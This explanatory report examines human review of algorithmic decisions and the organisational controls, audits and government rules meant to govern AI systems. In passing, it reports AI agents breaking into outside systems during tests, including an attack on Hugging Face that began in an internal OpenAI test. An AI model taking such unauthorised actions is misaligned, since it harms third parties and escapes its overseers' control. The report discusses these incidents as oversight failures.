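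Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company that expects anything it admits to be used as evidence has a reason to admit less. METR acknowledged a related worry that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and said this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI had published what went wrong, so secrecy at one company can leave similar failures undiscovered at another.

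## Why a person checking each decision is not enough

Most of the systems that caused these harms had a person whose job was to check them. Detectives were supposed to confirm face matches, Dutch officials reviewed the applications the risk model selected, and Uber's test driver was supposed to watch the road. Lawmakers often treat having a person review each case as the safeguard that makes an automated decision acceptable.

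### What the rules ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and software manuals. They take three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | A token human check can be enough to escape the rule |
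| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on government face recognition | No document sets a standard for "meaningful" |

Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human review after an automated decision. This puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know how to use that right. Very few people with false debts from Robodebt reached the tribunal.

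Green concludes that most people cannot do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried that the program might be inaccurate or biased, but allowed judges to consult it at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it brings in the errors that worried the court. Green thinks the court should have examined the software instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

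This second criticism depends partly on the first, because an agency could safely use a mediocre algorithm if reviewers reliably caught its errors.

### Deferring to the machine and overruling it

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

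Reviewers also reject good advice, and they may do so more often for some groups than for others. American judges have often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Simply telling staff to disagree with the computer more often may therefore make decisions less fair.

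Time pressure makes automation bias worse, because looking for contrary evidence takes much longer than accepting the output. People also become less attentive after long periods without errors.

People can also lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28 per cent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was the cause, though, using it weakened the skill doctors need to notice its mistakes.

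The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying problem in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her conclusion is too pessimistic for many of the systems that have done serious harm. For example, a caseworker with a claimant's payslips could easily have seen that a Robodebt calculation was wrong.

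### Experiments on people working with AI

Two large reviews of experiments suggest when a person improves on AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. To combine results measured in different ways, both reviews express differences as multiples of the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

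| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse (171 results) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone. In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

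One experiment in the 2024 review used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, little better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

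This weakens a common justification for human review. If an agency buys software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, staff will probably make the predictions worse when they overrule it. Review is more promising where staff have relevant information that the software lacks, as they did in the benefits cases.

These findings measure average performance, but oversight is meant to reduce harm. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one disastrous decision may be well worth having, and neither review measured this benefit. The 2026 figures are also somewhat less certain because AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI agent mostly agreed with the first.

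A popular remedy is to have the software explain its output. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review found that people improved more when they were given explanations. The later result is only a correlation, and explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They did significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

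### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that involved repaying borrowed money. They used the results to train two versions of an AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" version ignored both.

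The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some with the fair version and some with the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

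The AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence can have this effect because it pushes thousands of choices in the same direction. The 477 people who had the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices, and a colleague checking them one by one would have found hardly any suspicious.

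In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Their answers suggest that an employer's priorities affect how its reviewers behave, though 13 volunteers cannot represent a whole profession.

People followed the AI much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three people to interview from five candidates, four of them equally qualified, after seeing AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how biased it was. Participants favoured the same group as the AI, up to 90 per cent of the time in some conditions. Human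 review did not prevent discrimination in either experiment.

### Reviewing 5,000 accusations

A reviewer who catches a fair number of errors may still fail to prevent most of the harm. Suppose a model flags 5,000 benefit claims as fraudulent and 4,000 of the flags are wrong. Caseworkers review every flagged claim and catch 30 per cent of the errors, which clears 1,200 innocent people and leaves 2,800 wrongly accused. If they also confirm all 1,000 correct flags, the agency will accuse 3,800 people, nearly three-quarters of them innocent. The model's 80 per cent error rate is high but realistic, since Michigan's unreviewed fraud findings were wrong even more often.

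Training might double the caseworkers' success rate to 60 per cent, which would still leave 1,600 people wrongly accused. Halving the number of false flags would help more, leaving 1,400 even if the caseworkers did no better. A manager who checked a sample of the flags before any letters went out could also suspend the model, which a caseworker normally cannot do. Michigan's agency failed to make such a check with MiDAS.

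### Call screeners who overruled wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done in 11,802 cases.

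Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Their judgement seems to have been sound, because social workers who followed up these cases offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the rest.

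Trained staff made real decisions about children in this study, so it deserves more weight than an online experiment with invented cases. It shows that automation bias is not inevitable. But staff still investigated more than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not capture. Staff also declined to investigate 34 per cent of all cases with the label, so the 43 per cent they declined among the mistaken ones only partly reflects an ability to spot errors. If reviewers cleared 43 per cent of the 4,000 false fraud flags, 2,280 people would still be wrongly accused.

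De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, with time to read them, so they had correct information even when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

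Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have had almost none of these advantages. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. It uses fixed rules to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna considers acceptable for that diagnosis. When they do not match, a doctor signs the denial, often as part of a large batch.

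Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is about 100 hours of work in total. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, according to figures quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

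Many of the tests cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal, according to an excerpt published by Consumer Action (2023). If so, the doctors who signed the denials would have learned of few of the errors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. When a claim fails only because two codes don't match, a doctor may have little to add, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing either, and it gives patients the false impression that a physician has considered their case.

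Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that state law requires an individual examination of each claim. Judge Dale Drozd ruled partly for Cigna, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He found that some claims came too late and that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment. The rest of the suit continues. According to a court filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses had not finished giving evidence in this case and a second class action.

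### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator often gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

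One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but the EDPS attributes their failure partly to poor training and dependence on the automation, neither of which they could have corrected in the few minutes before the crash.

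The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit followed the same pattern. Green notes that all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief said on television that the technology had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the software and set the rules for it, and Green argues that they and the companies bore more of the responsibility.

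This does not excuse the operator. The detective could have investigated properly, and Uber's driver could have put her phone away. But if an organisation disciplines one person and changes nothing else, the next operator will work under the same conditions. Requiring human review can make it easier for an organisation to respond this way, because there is always somebody to blame.

### When review works

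Supporters of human review can reply that most of these failures come from doing it badly, and the Allegheny study supports this reply. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The EDPS and Gaube and colleagues both build on these, the latter in a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre. The two fuller lists can be reduced to five conditions.

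| Condition | What the reviewer needs | An example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence about the case, and signs that the system may be wrong | Dutch officials did not know why an application had a high risk score |
| Ability | Enough training and practice to judge the case independently | Judges and police in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for domestic violence risk |
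| Authority | Power to change the outcome without fear of punishment | Some Polish job centre managers forbade overrides |
| Motive | A reason to look for errors | Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence | Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial |

Some methods can make good review more likely. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's, so that its output is less likely to sway them. Training that includes examples of the system failing can reduce automation bias, although Green cites evidence that training cannot eliminate it. A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but each may rely on the other to be careful. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers.

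An organisation can also measure how well its reviewers perform. Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A welfare agency could similarly mix claims it knows to be innocent with those flagged for fraud and count how many the caseworkers clear. This would tell the agency far more than how often staff agree with the machine. Spanish police, for example, followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure doesn't show how carefully they checked.

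Reviewers control almost none of the conditions that careful review depends on. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act can require that a reviewer be able to reject an output, but the employer decides how many cases that person gets, what records they can open and whether their manager welcomes disagreement. If the Cigna director who denied 60,000 claims in a month had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken 5,000 hours, which is a month's full-time work for about thirty doctors. Only Cigna could have hired those doctors or sent the director fewer claims.

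## What an organisation has to do: roles, controls and the power to stop

Giving reviewers enough time is one of about ten jobs that only the organisation can do. Most are ordinary management tasks that banks and airlines did in some form long before anyone applied them to AI. An invented bank can show how the jobs fit together. Its model looks for signs of fraud and freezes the accounts with the highest scores. Freezing an account can stop a thief, but a mistaken freeze can leave a customer unable to buy food or pay the rent.

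### Before the system starts

The bank needs an inventory of every system that makes or influences decisions, because nobody can check a system they don't know about. Compiling one is difficult because departments buy software without telling one another, and suppliers add AI features to products the bank already uses. The inventory should include fixed-rule systems, since an inventory restricted to machine learning would have left out Robodebt and Cigna's PxDx.

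Each system then gets a risk grade, which determines how much checking it receives. The grade depends on how badly an error could hurt someone, how many people the system affects, and whether they would notice an error and could get it reversed. The fraud model gets a high grade, and a program that sorts the bank's internal mail gets a low one. A team that is keen to launch has a reason to grade its own system low, so someone outside the team should approve the grade.

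One named person should own the system, which means answering for how it behaves and being able to change or withdraw it. An owner who cannot withdraw it can be blamed for harm without having the power to stop it. Ownership should not fall to a committee, because each member can assume that another is watching.

Before launch, the bank tests the model on old cases whose outcome it knows, and it should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Suppose it decides that at most 2 per cent of freezes may affect innocent customers, and the test gives 6 per cent. If nobody had written down the 2 per cent limit, people who had spent a year on the project would probably find reasons to accept 6. The bank should also set a pass mark for each large group of customers, as well as an overall one.

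It also needs limits on what the model can do. It might allow at most 200 freezes a day and always leave a customer enough money for a week's food. These limits work when nobody is watching, if someone has tested them. Knight Capital's limit was useless because nobody had connected it to the trading software.

### While the system runs

Criminals and customers change their behaviour, so a model that passed its tests in March may be failing by September. Somebody has to keep measuring the error rate, and the bank should decide in advance what rate requires that person to act.

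Complaints reveal errors that the bank's own data may not, because a customer with a frozen account knows whether they committed fraud. A sudden rise in complaints is a useful warning, but a low number offers little reassurance because many people never complain. Staff also need a way to report problems without going through their own manager, who may be the person who wanted the system.

Someone must also have the authority to suspend the model at any time, including nights and weekends. The bank has to settle beforehand what evidence is enough to suspend it, who can approve a restart, and how to catch fraud in the meantime. Thieves will empty some accounts while the model is off, so a partial stop is often better, such as letting the model flag accounts while people decide which ones to freeze. Whoever suspends the model should not be penalised for a reasonable false alarm, or the next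 person will wait too long.

The last two jobs belong to internal audit, which checks whether all of this happens in practice, and a board committee, which receives the auditors' results and can make managers act on them.

### What a check of 50 decisions can find

One form of monitoring that takes little staff time is to pick decisions at random and investigate each of them thoroughly. Suppose 10 per cent of the bank's freezes are wrong. The chance that 50 randomly chosen freezes are all correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a check of 50 has about a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At half an hour per case, the check takes 25 hours.

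A single error doesn't show that the system has failed, because a model that met the bank's 2 per cent standard would still produce at least one error in 64 per cent of such checks. A better rule would be to act when three or more of the 50 are wrong. A model with a 10 per cent error rate would trigger this rule in 89 per cent of checks, while one with a 2 per cent rate would trigger it in only 8 per cent.

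The arithmetic strongly supports the claim that someone assigned to check could have found errors as common as those in Michigan's fraud findings. That support weakens quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that a check of 50 includes an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

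Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in six of 141,006 test runs. A random check of 50 runs would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including any of them. To find failures this rare, a company has to search all its records for warning signs, and it needs limits that hold even when the search misses something.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises three in ten errors has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sample of 50, and one who recognises none will find nothing, however large the sample. An officer who trusted Robodebt's averaging would have repeated the sum, got the same answer and approved the debt. The reviewer needs evidence that the system did not use, such as a payslip or a phone call to the customer.

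A sample of frozen accounts does not include the frauds the model missed. If the errors fall mainly on a small group, a random sample of 50 may include only one or two of its members, so the bank should sample that group separately.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promotes the three lines model for dividing this work. The first line is the people who run the system, including its owner, the engineers and the staff who review cases. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who set the rules, approve the risk grades and pass marks, and check that the first line keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

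If the bank's model starts freezing too many accounts, the model's owner should notice. If the owner doesn't, the risk team should ask why the monthly error figure is late or has jumped. The auditors check whether the risk team would have asked, perhaps by picking three past months and tracing what happened to the figure. Separating these roles keeps people from judging their own work. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch should not set the standard the model must meet, and an auditor who helped design a control is a poor judge of whether it works.

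A bank can fill every oversight role and still have only nominal oversight. British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, but many banks still failed or needed rescuing. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

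### The NIST and ISO frameworks

Two published frameworks help organisations put these jobs in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern (assign roles and set policy), map (establish what the system is for and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the system) and manage (decide what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead).

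The framework covers most of the bank's list, including an inventory, assessors who did not build the system, and a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended. Its main addition is the mapping stage. An organisation that starts with measurement tends to measure what is easy, such as average accuracy, and may never ask who is harmed by the errors. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A bank could follow the framework carefully and conclude that freezing innocent people's accounts 10 per cent of the time is tolerable.

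ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements that an outside certifier can check, which gives customers and regulators stronger evidence than a company's own assurance. An organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, run its controls, audit itself at planned intervals, report the results to senior management and correct what went wrong. The standard lists 38 controls, and an organisation has to justify leaving any of them out.

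The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not the quality of any particular system. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, more than a year before its models broke into outside systems during tests. The certifier may not have examined those tests. No certificate rules out accidents, and this one did not guarantee that anybody had checked whether a test environment was connected to the internet.

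### Internal audit at an AI developer

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels at which internal auditors could work at the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and safeguards block misuse | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
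| System | Access controls, activity logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can override them, and how problems reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Developers already pay outsiders to test their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole. They add that outside checks mostly leave out how the company uses its models internally before release. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Most of OpenAI's known failures, such as letting the test continue after the June alert, were at the two cheaper levels. An auditor with no expertise in machine learning could have found out who had the authority to stop a test by asking a few people on the team.

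Annual audits would lag behind model releases. By the paper's figures, a major model appears about every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest different schedules for different risks. This makes sense because a finding about who can stop a test will stay true for longer than one about a particular safeguard.

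Auditors do better work when they can read code and logs, but each additional person with access increases the risk that a valuable model will leak. Employees pose less of this risk than an outside firm, but their independence is more open to doubt. The paper favours a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them can see.

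Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, are already expected to make someone responsible for checking their risk controls and to report the results to the board. The code doesn't require an internal audit department to do the checking.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. The companies agreed on dates for them at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December.

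| Commitment | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeping them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
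| External auditor | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from everyone above and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This structure is sound, and close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The dates are less demanding than they look. The auditors will start up to a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that they have no deadline for finishing. The board committees need only "aim" to meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

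The December statement may also have weakened the second commitment. In September the internal team's job was to check whether the controls worked, as internal auditors do. The December statement describes a team that will "monitor model safety", which sounds more like the second line's job. If the same people do both jobs, they will be checking their own monitoring.

In Mascellino's summary, the accord requires companies to fix problems but doesn't specify who may halt a test or a training run, and it includes no channel for outsiders to report harm. Both omissions matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

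The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, and that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off a list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The omission is notable because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises.

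Supporters see the accord as a quick first step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters "this is a start", and the document leaves room for later laws. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while the EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step but said it leaves questions unanswered. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. That is a fair reason to do much of the work inside the companies, but a weak one for keeping others out, since outside researchers were able to examine what OpenAI's agents had done once the company gave them access to its records.

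Critics mainly object that the companies will supervise themselves. A German campaign group complains in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026) that the companies will also agree on the safety standards among themselves. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the costs. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord also needs rules for auditors.

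The critics are right about the incentives. The companies will most want to break their voluntary promise when an audit threatens to delay an important release. But the accord gives employees and directors a public commitment they can cite, and a later law could make the same four steps compulsory. Outsiders will learn whether the accord has changed anything only if the companies publish what their auditors find.

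### Evidence that internal controls reduce harm

There is little direct evidence from AI. Gomez and colleagues argue from auditing standards and theory rather than from results. Investigations of disasters often find missing controls, but nobody investigates companies that had no disaster, and some of those may lack the same controls.

Finance has better data. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Matthew Ege (2015) found that misconduct by managers was less likely at companies with better internal audit departments, even after allowing for the quality of their boards and external auditors. Neither study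 was an experiment, and cautious executives may both hire strong auditors and take fewer risks. But the results fit the parliamentary commission's finding that control staff were ineffective because they had low status.

The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government. Airlines searched flight recordings for near misses, encouraged crews to report mistakes without fear of punishment, and shared what they learned. This is the most encouraging example because it shows organisations finding rare dangers before they kill anyone. However, cockpit warning systems also improved and a powerful regulator was involved throughout, so the airlines' internal controls explain only part of the fall.

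Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, with mixed results. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams began using one. When Ontario made hospitals adopt checklists, a before-and-after study of 101 hospitals found no significant fall in deaths. The hospitals reported that almost everyone used the list, but a team can tick the boxes without having the conversation the list is meant to start. Companies that form a safety team because of a deadline could easily meet the requirement in the same way, without making their systems safer.

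### Overseers who depend on the people they oversee

The main objection to internal oversight is that the overseers work for the organisation they are supposed to check. Managers influence their pay and promotion, and often decide what they can see. In a 2015 survey of chief audit executives by Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg, more than half said they had been directed at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Internal auditors are supposed to have more protection from managers than anyone else in the company, so the pressure on an ordinary safety team may well be worse.

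Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The plane's flight-control software could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39 per cent of the employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

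AI developers face similar pressure. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, while executives called for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI staff saw the danger, and another internal team would have helped only if its warnings had reached someone prepared to delay the work.

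A board can reduce this dependence by appointing, paying and dismissing the chief auditor itself, meeting the auditor without managers present, and requiring managers to give a written reason whenever they reject a finding. This works less well where one person controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, for example, so he can replace directors who displease him, including those on an independent committee.

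Independence also has a drawback, because auditors who keep their distance from the engineers hear less of what the engineers know. An outside inspector has to ask for the logs, while a colleague may hear about a strange message board over lunch. An organisation therefore needs insiders to find problems early, and someone it cannot dismiss needs to know what they found.

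## Government agencies: justifying a system before it is used

People on benefits cannot switch to another welfare agency the way customers can leave a bank that freezes the wrong accounts, and some government agencies can arrest or deport people. These are good reasons to make an agency justify a system before using it on the public. Several governments now require this in some form. Their rules differ most in whether anyone outside the agency can reject a system.

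### Green's two stages

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would violate basic rights however accurate the algorithm was. If not, the agency considers how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances, and whether tests have shown that the algorithm is accurate and fair. The algorithm must also be open to inspection, and the agency needs stronger evidence when an error could do more harm. The examples below are not Green's.

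| Need for individual judgement | Trustworthiness of the algorithm | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Mainly or only the algorithm | Checking whether an applicant has reached pension age |
| Low | Low | People, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | Calculating a benefit from unreliable income data |
| High | High | People, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | Screening calls about child abuse with a well-tested risk score |
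| High | Low | Only people | Deciding whether someone meant to commit fraud, from two records that disagree |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public first, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if decisions improved and reviewers could do the job expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the reviewers, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

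In the second stage, the agency publishes its case and waits for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and discuss it at a public meeting, and the elected council then accepts or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

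Requiring a public justification could have exposed Robodebt. The justification would have had to describe income averaging, which the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention, and welfare lawyers would have recognised the problem. Laboratory experiments are a less certain safeguard. Allegheny County's call screeners caught wrong scores partly because they could look up a family's records, and a test with invented cases might not have shown this. Public approval is also weak protection for unpopular groups, since voters may be happy with a system that treats benefit claimants harshly.

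None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test human review before using it or to get public approval for an algorithm, though several required some kind of impact assessment.

### How Canada's score sets duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including software that follows fixed rules. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with more than 100 questions, and publish the results.

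Some questions add risk points. They ask, for instance, whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether a decision is reversible and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. Other questions give credit for precautions such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available credit, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level.

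| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

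Suppose a department's system scores 58 per cent, which is Level III. With enough credit for precautions, its score falls to 49.3 per cent, or Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or a senior official to approve the system. That may be reasonable if the precautions work, but the department answers the questions itself and has a reason to give itself too much credit.

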